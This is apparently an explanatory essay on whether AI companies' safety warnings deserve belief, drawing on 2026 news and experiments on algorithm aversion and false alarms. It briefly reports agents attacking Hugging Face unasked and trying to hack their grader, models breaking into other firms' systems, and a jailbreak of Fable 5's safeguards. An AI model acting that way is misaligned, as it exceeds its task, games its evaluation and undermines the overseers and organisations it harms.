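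The following weekend, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack these systems, which had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

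He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The second and third depend on other companies and governments.

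### What the companies stand to gain

Journalists soon asked about the companies' motives for these warnings. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, Garance Burke suggested that the companies wanted to influence the rules for their own industry and attract investors before selling shares to the public. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Burke that talk of extinction distracts from existing dangers, such as the use of AI in war. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training its most advanced models.

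Michael Serazio, a communication scholar at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that fear helps sell AI. He reasons that customers who believe AI can end civilisation will assume it can answer their emails. He notes that in March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and called for a pause. Hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed.

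The critics' points can be combined into one argument:

1. Warning that AI is dangerous advertises its power.
2. Warnings invite rules that favour the companies already in the lead.
3. Earlier warnings did not come true.
4. People should therefore discount the new ones.

Few critics fully defend the claim that these warnings are marketing. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, and thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But he objects that Amodei's own company is winning the race, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He sees the conflict of interest as a reason for stricter outside control, not for ignoring the danger.

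The first premise, that danger sells, is plausible for investors but weaker for ordinary customers. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. If danger were the industry's best sales pitch, its paid advertising would probably mention it. Companies also have reasons to hide danger. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a 29 September *New York Times* report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised by their staff, and that the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems some months later. A company that exaggerated danger to impress customers would have had little reason to dismiss those concerns.

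The second premise has better support. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement that slowed every company equally could preserve Anthropic's lead. But the same agreement would also be the sensible policy if he were right about the danger, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. His commercial interest in the proposal is a good reason to let someone else design the rules, as Karpf wants, but it is weak evidence about whether they are needed.

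The third premise needs to be checked warning by warning.

| Warning | What it said could happen | By when | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, February 2019 | People misuse such models for fake news, impersonation and spam. | No date | OpenAI found no misuse of the early releases, but people have since misused stronger models. |
| Open letter, March 2023 | AI poses profound risks to humanity. | No date | No catastrophe has occurred. |
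| Coxon, September 2026 | AI is out of control. | End of 2027 | The date has not passed. |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of agents takes over the internet. | March to September 2027 | The dates have not passed. |

The two older warnings gave no date or probability, so they can't strictly have failed, but they don't deserve much credit either. The newer ones are easier to check, though both describe only what could happen. Amodei himself thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world and studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling later ones. Someone who rejected the letter's proposal in 2023 could therefore consistently support a slowdown now.

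Weak policy proposals can also make a warning less credible. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticised an essay in which Amodei described extreme dangers but favoured starting with transparency rules, a response it considered too timid if he believed what he wrote. The mismatch made it easy to dismiss him as another executive "crying wolf". His call for limits on the rate of progress partly answers this criticism.

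### Scott Alexander's three replies

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the theory that companies warn about AI risk for profit is clearly false. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he answers three parts of the sceptics' argument.

His first reply is that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about the danger. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about it. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an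 AI company worth $3 billion and is not worried, so a financial interest in AI does not always lead people to warn about it.

This reply leaves all three premises standing but blocks the conclusion. In the example from the first section, a listener who began with a 20% belief reached 27% after hearing a promoter and 69% after hearing a careful source. If both make the claim independently, the listener should reach 77%:

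(0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.162 / 0.21 ≈ 77%

Ignoring the promoter would lower the belief only from 77% to 69%, so once independent experts agree, the companies' motives matter much less. But the calculation makes Alexander's case look stronger than it is. Researchers read the same papers and influence one another, so their opinions are not fully independent. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting AI catastrophes, so there is no basis for assuming that any expert is as accurate as the careful source. Worried researchers may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

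Alexander's second reply is that the executives held these views before they had anything to sell. Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence might destroy humanity in a recorded debate in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could learn to cooperate on safety. That year he also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid an arms race. Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development is a version of the same idea.

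This is strong evidence that Amodei is sincere, but he could still be wrong. Alexander describes him at OpenAI as constantly insisting that the company's work was too dangerous to release. Even an honest warning provides little information about a particular model if the same person gives it about every model. Amodei's record is somewhat better than that, because he opposed a pause in 2023 and changed his mind when the models changed. The reply also doesn't answer the first two premises, since a sincere warning can still impress investors or lead to favourable rules.

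The third reply, that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", is the only one that directly addresses the first two premises. Serazio describes AI as deeply unpopular, and telling an uneasy public that a product may kill them is a strange way to attract customers. It also gives governments a reason to take the product away. But the reply works only against the claim that the warnings are a deliberate strategy, and Serazio says they help to sell AI "intentional or not".

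None of the three replies addresses the premise that earlier warnings failed. How much a failed warning should count depends on the stated probability of the harm. Experiments are needed to measure how much people actually count it.

Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than essays, because people rarely give up a lot for a claim they don't believe. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in Anthropic shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked $2 million by refusing to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI also made a sacrifice when it paused training, though it is about to sell shares and may recover some of the loss through a better reputation.

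### The export-control order of June 2026

Officials had acted against an AI model three months before Coxon resigned. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations, according to the German broadcaster DW. Fable was a version of Mythos with restrictions on cybersecurity work. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the White House on 11 June that users could get around those restrictions. Amazon invests in Anthropic, and a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) also traces the officials' order to Jassy's call.

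Senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, spent the next day trying to persuade Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic then received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to 董's *美国“前沿模型武器化”思路“昭然若揭*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

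Anthropic thought the government was overreacting. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details, but that the company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a method of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, someone had used the method to find a few minor software flaws. All of them were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

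Anthropic, the company that had warned most about AI, was now playing down a danger that officials insisted was real, and they distrusted its reassurances. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that an unnamed official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* gives a different cause. The two explanations could both be true, and the government did not publish its reasons at the time.

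On either account, officials reacted to something specific they had seen or suspected, rather than to a general warning. Anthropic's earlier statements may still have mattered indirectly. A way around Fable's safeguards would alarm only someone who already believed the model was dangerous, and Anthropic had encouraged that belief by restricting Mythos. Government testers had also examined Fable's safeguards before its release, so officials did not have to rely on the company's word.

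The administration loosened the order in stages. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that by 27 June the administration was deciding which companies could use Anthropic's new models, and that OpenAI had agreed to let it screen the users of OpenAI's next model. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a review. The models returned on 1 July.

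The episode gives Alexander's third reply some support. Anthropic lost its two best products for nearly three weeks, shortly after it had confidentially filed to sell shares. A company that advertises its products as dangerous risks a government believing it and restricting them. But investors were not clearly deterred. Anthropic was reportedly valued at more than $900 billion in June, and by late September its leaked prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion. Growing profits and better models could explain the increase, but so could the impression that a product worth restricting must be powerful.

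### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it only "morally binding". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

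The administration's language suggests that it had not accepted the companies' warnings. Trump had called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and Sacks had blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Basu instead presents the Accord as Washington's response to an alarming series of safety failures. The reported terms fit that account, since audits and internal controls are a natural response to models that escape from tests and hack other companies. But none of the terms slows AI development, which was Amodei's main request.

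Still, nobody can cleanly separate the incidents from the warnings. The attack on Hugging Face was one of Amodei's two reasons for writing, and his essay and Coxon's post brought such incidents to a much larger audience. Some sceptics doubt the incidents too. *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026) describes the view that the incidents show only slapdash security, or that the companies' admissions were publicity stunts. But slapdash security would itself be a danger, as Parnas argued about unreliable missile software.

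The Accord fits poorly with the claim that companies warn to obtain favourable rules. It has no legal force and places no burden on smaller rivals, so it does not protect the signatories from competition. A sceptic could answer that the signatories wanted permission to police themselves all along, but the claim no longer predicts anything if strict regulation and the absence of regulation both count as proof of the same motive.

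Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks celebrated the companies for "accepting responsibility". Basu notes that the document refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations, which leaves room for tougher federal rules later. By early December Amodei was proposing principles for such laws. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposals, including required risk assessments, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

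Some officials distrust Anthropic without dismissing the danger it describes. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has ruled out the company's return as a supplier and thinks export controls can keep AI companies in line, Stan reported in October 2026 (*Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). "You can't give models the control over humans," Michael said.

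## Experiments on how one failure or false alarm affects later judgements

In June 2026, forum users cited the old headline about GPT-2 as a reason to ignore Anthropic's new warning. The GPT-2 episode may have made them sceptical, or they may have been sceptical already and cited a familiar example. Experiments can separate these possibilities because researchers randomly choose who hears about a failure, then compare the groups' later judgements. Psychologists and economists have studied reactions to algorithms' mistakes this way. Research on false alarms is mostly about weather warnings, and much of it relies on surveys and casualty records.

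### Algorithmic transference

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how much home care disabled residents would receive. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports an experiment in which 205 people read a version of this news story. Half read that an algorithm had made the cut, and half that a person had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or a person) doing the same job in Kentucky was to get the calculations wrong. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

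Longoni and colleagues call this "algorithmic transference", meaning that people generalize from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than from one person's failure to other people. They ran 13 studies with 3,724 people in total. The table shows four of them.

| Participants | Failure they read about | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 people who do paid tasks online | Disability care in Arkansas | 5.32 | 4.84 |
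| 300 people matched to the US population | Welfare payments in Britain | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| 202 technology workers | False accusations of benefit fraud in Michigan | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| 502 people who do paid tasks online | Unemployment benefits in Michigan | 5.44 | 4.77 |

Knowing about technology did not reduce the effect. It was as strong among the technology workers as among the general public. In the study of unemployment benefits, participants took a 16-question quiz on AI and algorithms, and those with high scores generalised as much as those with low scores.

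The effect is modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story in the Arkansas study would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The first three studies also lack a group that read about no failure. Participants may already have trusted algorithms less than people before reading the story, so the story may not have caused the gap. In the fourth study, the researchers gave both groups a common starting point by telling them that 35 to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong, but this figure did not distinguish between calculations by algorithms and by people.

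### How alike the systems seem

A further experiment deals with this problem better. Longoni and colleagues suspected that people generalise because they think algorithms are all much the same. Participants rated the algorithms doing such work across the country as more alike (5.60 out of 7) than the people doing it (4.46). The researchers then told half of a new group of 403 participants that states use different contractors, so their algorithms or staff have very little in common.

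Without the remark about contractors, participants rated the chance of a second failure at 5.28 for an algorithm and 4.39 for a person. With it, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, a gap small enough to be due to chance. If participants had considered all algorithms unreliable, the remark should not have removed the difference.

The effect also disappeared when participants read that a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. They rated the chance of error at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm working alone and 4.60 for a person. This result is harder to interpret because people may just expect a human to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

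Transference is sometimes reasonable. If one contractor sells the same program to several states, an error in Arkansas is strong evidence about Kentucky, whereas two employees cannot share a fault in this way. Longoni and colleagues think government algorithms are unlikely to resemble one another, because agencies either build their own or hire various contractors. But most participants had no way of knowing this, and those who were told in a few words adjusted their answers, so the mistake was mainly about the facts.

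People generalised less from one company to another than from one algorithm to another. In a study of 299 people, the average rating was 5.14 for a second algorithm, 4.46 for a second person and 4.21 for a second brand. Longoni and colleagues also cite Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), who found that people judge a company less harshly when an algorithm caused the harm than when a person did. The two findings suggest that a company with a faulty AI product may damage the reputation of AI more than its own, though nobody has tested this directly.

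Transference can affect what people do as well as what they expect. In a sample matched to the US population, people who had read about an algorithm's failure were more reluctant to apply for disability benefits that an algorithm would calculate. Their reluctance averaged 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.63 among people who had read about a person's failure and would have a person assess them. Both averages are on the willing side of the scale, so most people would probably still have applied.

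### Moral spillover

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) studied deliberate wrongdoing rather than the mistakes that Longoni and colleagues studied, and included the comparison group that the Arkansas study lacked. Its 720 participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work, and this disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other version, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants, or human assistants, were to behave immorally in various ways.

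In a second experiment with 684 people, the researchers gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general".

| Group that participants judged | After ordinary behaviour | After wrongdoing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

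One assistant's wrongdoing lowered people's opinion of similar assistants, and the size of the drop showed no statistically significant difference between chatbots and humans. The AI assistant's wrongdoing also made people think worse of AIs in general, but the human assistant's made no detectable difference to their opinion of humanity. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, and suggest that people see AIs as a more uniform group than humans.

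The name is a little unfair to the participants, who still considered AIs in general less likely to behave immorally than humans, even after reading about the malicious AI. They also had good reason to revise their opinion of AIs more than their opinion of humans, because they knew less about AIs. Suppose someone has known 200 people, 20 of whom behaved badly, and has used 10 AI systems, one of which did, so that the rate of bad behaviour is 10% for both. One more bad person leaves the rate for people at about 10% (21 in 201), while one more bad AI raises the rate for AIs to 18% (2 in 11).

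The experiment matters for safety warnings because the spillover increased suspicion of AI. A person who hears that one company's agents have broken into another company's computers may be more willing to believe that other AI systems could do the same. People who hear that an AI product is too weak to do its job may instead conclude that it is less capable of causing harm. Manoli and colleagues tested only the first kind of story.

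### Algorithm aversion

People also react strongly when they watch a single system make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Some participants first saw how the model had performed, some how they had performed themselves, some both, and some neither. All then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

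The model forecast more accurately than humans in all five studies. Human forecasters' errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's in the business-school task and 90 to 97% larger in a task about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of people who had seen the model outperform a human, and the effect was clear in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

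In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing how humans had done hardly changed people's confidence in human forecasts, although the humans made larger errors than the model. Confidence in human forecasts fell significantly in only one of the four studies.

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. Dietvorst and colleagues had introduced it as sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts", but in the first study its forecasts were off by an average of 23 percentiles. A student it placed in the middle of the class might easily have finished in the top third. The participants' mistake was to bet on their own forecasts, which were even less accurate. Most of those who had seen both sets of results did so, although they were about equally confident in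 the model and in themselves.

The favourable introduction is the closest that any of these experiments comes to a promise. But every participant read it, so the results cannot show whether people would have forgiven a model that was described more modestly.

Later work suggests that people judge algorithms harshly partly because they distrust new methods. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, told 594 people about a college that wanted to identify applicants who would fail to graduate. Either a human admissions officer or an algorithm missed 16 of the 30 students it should have found. Some participants read that the college had used an admissions officer for this for the past ten years, as most other colleges did, and others read the same about an algorithm.

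| Usual method | Would still recommend humans after the officer's errors | Would still recommend algorithms after the algorithm's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human officers | 55% | 11% |
| Algorithms | 18% | 19% |

People were five times as likely to stand by the officer as by the algorithm when humans were the usual choice, but they abandoned either one about equally often when algorithms were the usual choice. Participants still rated the algorithm's errors as more serious, but the gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31 on a six-point scale. A second study, about testing loudspeakers, found a similar reduction.

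Participants may also have assumed that a method described as long established worked, since colleges would be unlikely to keep using a useless one. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about older experiments. Longoni and colleagues published theirs just before ChatGPT appeared, and people who now use AI every day may treat its mistakes more like a colleague's.

### Failures at easy tasks and successes at hard ones

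The size of the reaction also depends on what the system got wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge an AI system by the standards they use for other people. A person who cannot do simple sums will probably struggle with algebra, but the same need not be true of an AI system.

A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. A teacher thinks a pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak at maths. Strong pupils answer an easy question correctly 98% of the time and weak ones 70%. On a hard question the figures are 60% and 20%. If the pupil gets the easy question wrong, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that he is strong as:

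0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30) ≈ 6%

If he gets the hard question wrong, the chance is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 33%. Getting an easy question wrong lowers the chance much more.

Now suppose that a program's success has nothing to do with how hard people find a question. A strong program answers 90% of all questions correctly and a weak one 70%. After any wrong answer, the chance that the program is strong is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. A teacher who applies the rule for pupils will put it at 6% after a mistake on an easy question, which is far too low.

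Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people make this error with 414 questions from an international school maths test. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of them correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and it did no better on questions that people found easy. They paid participants to predict whether ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would answer a given question correctly. Participants expected both to do worse on questions that people find hard, though difficulty affected their predictions about ChatGPT only about half as much. Learning that ChatGPT had failed a question lowered their expectations of it more if the question was easy, and learning that it had answered correctly raised them more if the question was hard.

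In another experiment, people decided over 60 rounds whether to give tasks to a human or an AI, which was better at the hard tasks and worse at the easy ones. After each round, they learned whether their choice had succeeded. When the AI had a name and seemed to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, including the tasks it was bad at. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% did. Each group had only about 60 people, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

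The researchers also tested parents and expectant parents with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children. Participants saw useless answers that Dewey had given to users. Some saw understandable mistakes, such as advice on where to install a car seat when someone had asked which brand to buy. Others saw bizarre ones, such as a recommendation of baby food in reply to the same question. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally unhelpful. After seeing the bizarre answers, 39% of participants chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% after the understandable ones. Only 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) later used Dewey.

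ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but the experiments are about how people reason, and similar reasoning appears in several of the cases. Watson's *Jeopardy!* win raised high hopes for what else it could do. GPT-5's counting mistakes made it seem less dangerous, because a person who cannot count is unlikely to be dangerous. In each case the inference would be sounder for a human than for a machine. Critics trying to show that AI is weak and companies trying to show that it is strong can both mislead people with accurate examples.

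However, people do not generalise to every kind of task. Dreyfuss and Raux cite Vafa and colleagues (2024), who found that people used a language model's ability in maths to judge its ability in physics, but not its grasp of literature. A disappointing cancer program may therefore have little effect on beliefs about AI's ability to hack, unless people think the two tasks require similar abilities.

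### Tornado warnings and the false-alarm effect

The most extensive evidence on the effects of failed warnings, as distinct from failed products, concerns tornadoes. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that nobody observes a tornado in the warned area at the stated time. Forecasters call this share the false-alarm ratio, and many of them worry that a high ratio teaches people to ignore warnings.

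Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared false-alarm ratios across the United States with records of deaths and injuries from 1986 onwards. After allowing for other influences, including tornado strength and how much notice people had, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. But casualty records do not show what the victims did, so the link to ignored warnings is an inference.

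For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 residents by telephone within a month of 17 severe storms and false alarms. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have taken protective action, which supports Simmons and Sutter's finding.

However, residents had little idea how often the warnings were wrong. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 out of 10, although the official ratio exceeded 50% in most places. Their ratings did not predict whether they took action. If people ignored warnings because they had counted the false ones, their own estimates should have been the best predictor. They may learn from experience without being able to estimate the false alarm rate accurately, or counties with high ratios may differ in some other way. On average, only 11%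 of the households the researchers tried to contact took part.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry-wolf effect for tornado warnings in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern US states. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because those who often take shelter more often notice that no tornado came.

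This was a weak test of the actual false alarm ratio because the ratio varied little among participants. In the average participant's county, about 87% of warnings over five years had been false, and roughly 30% of participants lived where every warning had been false. Few lived in places where warnings usually came true, so the survey could not show how people behave there.

Lim and colleagues also asked people how a false alarm would affect their response to the next warning. About 58% agreed they would be more likely to listen and follow directions, while 38% agreed they would be more likely to second-guess it. Fifty-five percent said they would look for more information before deciding what to do. People may overstate how sensibly they would behave, but the last answer suggests that false alarms may cause delay more often than outright disbelief. In Carnation, a town where emergency sirens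 have repeatedly sounded in error, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real. A short delay can be fatal in a tornado but would matter much less for a danger several months away.

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take shelter. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that reducing false alarms still had merit. Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and colleagues, who found that both missed tornadoes and false alarms reduced trust in the National Weather Service. An AI company that kept quiet about a danger to avoid raising a false alarm could lose trust in the same way if the danger became real.

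The tornado research applies only loosely to AI. The weather service has no product to sell. It issues many warnings, each for a particular place and time, and residents soon know whether a tornado has come. Warnings about AI are far fewer, and many give no date, so people must decide for themselves whether one has failed. They may disagree on what counts as a failure. When Trainor and colleagues asked residents to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable prediction that did not come true, while 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 could fit either description, but only the second is a good reason to distrust the company's judgement.

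### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Even a warning that is not false could affect how people judge other risks, for example by distracting them from existing harms, as Sarah Shoker argued. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits.

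The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. This counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a legislature has limited time, and a hearing on extinction may replace one on discrimination even if all the legislators care about both.

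### How to test the effect of a broken promise

A product can fail without having been oversold, and a company can miss a promised date with a product that eventually works, as Google did with driverless cars. None of these experiments varied what people had been led to expect of an AI product and then measured whether they believed a safety warning, so they only indirectly support the common claim that failed promises make people dismiss warnings. For that claim to hold, disappointment with a promise must make people doubt a warning, often one about a different company and a different kind of AI. Transference shows that people can generalize in some of these ways, but the spillover from Ezal's wrongdoing suggests that a bad experience with one AI could also make warnings more believable.

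A direct test would vary only what the company promised about its product. All participants would read about a medical program that gives correct advice in 70% of cases. Half would learn that the company had advertised 70%, and half that it had advertised 95%. Everyone would then read the same warning that a new AI model could help criminals break into hospital networks. They would estimate how likely the model was to have this ability and how likely it was to cause serious harm, and say whether they supported precautions.

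The researchers would also vary whether the warning came from the company that sold the medical program, a rival company or a university laboratory with nothing to sell, because different explanations predict different results.

| Effect of the broken promise | Expected change in belief in the warning |
|---|---|
| People distrust the company that made it. | Belief falls only when that company gives the warning. |
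| People distrust AI companies in general. | Belief falls for both companies but not for the university. |
| People think AI is less capable than they had supposed. | Belief falls for all three sources. |
| People think AI is more dangerous than they had supposed. | Belief rises for all three sources. |

To tell a distorted change in belief from a justified one, the researchers would have to give participants each source's record of true and false claims. They could then use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much a participant's belief should change and compare this with how much it actually changed.

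The experiment would need to be large. The effect in the Arkansas study was about 0.36 standard deviations, and the link between a broken promise and a warning is less direct, so the effect might be half that size. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 480 people in each group. Testing whether the effect differs by that same amount between two sources would take about twice as many per group, or roughly 5,800 people across the six groups. The researchers should also question participants again some weeks later, since an effect that fades within days would matter little for policy. Legislators and their staff would need a separate study, because they can consult experts before they act and have often heard the same companies make promises for years.

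## What news coverage and national polls show

In an experiment, researchers choose what each participant reads about AI. Outside experiments, people learn about companies' promises and failures largely from the news, and national polls roughly measure what they believe.

### How a content analysis works

A content analysis turns news coverage into numbers. Researchers choose outlets and dates, write questions to ask about every article, and train people called coders to answer them. Several coders read some of the same articles so that the researchers can check how often they agree, because if they often disagree, the results depend on who read the articles.

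Vicsek and colleagues used this method on 208 articles about AI that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students recorded 40 features of each article, such as whom it quoted and whether it mentioned benefits or costs. Their agreement generally exceeded 0.80, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The period is well suited to studying disappointment with AI because most of the promised dates for driverless cars had recently passed, IBM sold the core of Watson Health in January 2022, and OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT.

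| Articles | Number | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 208 | 46% | 37% |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| *The New York Times* | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| *The Washington Post* | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| Quoting only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Quoting people with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Quoting only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

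The overall lean towards benefits comes entirely from the *Journal*, which published nearly half the articles. In the other two newspapers combined, 46% of articles stressed costs and 34% stressed benefits.

Tone varied even more with the people quoted. Benefits dominated 71% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, including university researchers describing their own systems. This does not prove that the sources set the tone, because a story about a new product usually has good news and a seller to quote, while a story about biased software may have neither. Journalists also did not always adopt their sources' tone. Among articles quoting only people with a stake, 38% in the *Times* still stressed costs, compared with 7% in the *Journal*.

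### Disappointment in the news before ChatGPT

Most of the 208 articles contained neither hype nor disappointment rhetoric, but disappointment was more common than hype. Hype usually took up only a sentence or two and came from someone developing the product, but some articles were about disappointment from the headline onwards. In July 2021 the *Times* called Watson "a sobering example of the pitfalls of technological hype and hubris". More than half of all the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings.

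Few writers worried that AI would become too powerful. Five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and writers who used them tended to criticise them as unrealistic. Some writers welcomed AI's slow progress because it would preserve jobs.

The reasoning in these articles is close to what worries critics of overpromising, in which people see AI fall short and conclude that it is less dangerous. The conclusion about jobs was reasonable for the products of the day, since software that cannot do a job will not replace the worker. But it was a poor guide to the future, because ChatGPT appeared five months after the last article. Vicsek and colleagues point out that reporting on AI's present limits can give readers the impression that little will change.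 However, they did not survey readers, and newspapers may have ignored extinction for reasons unrelated to failed products.

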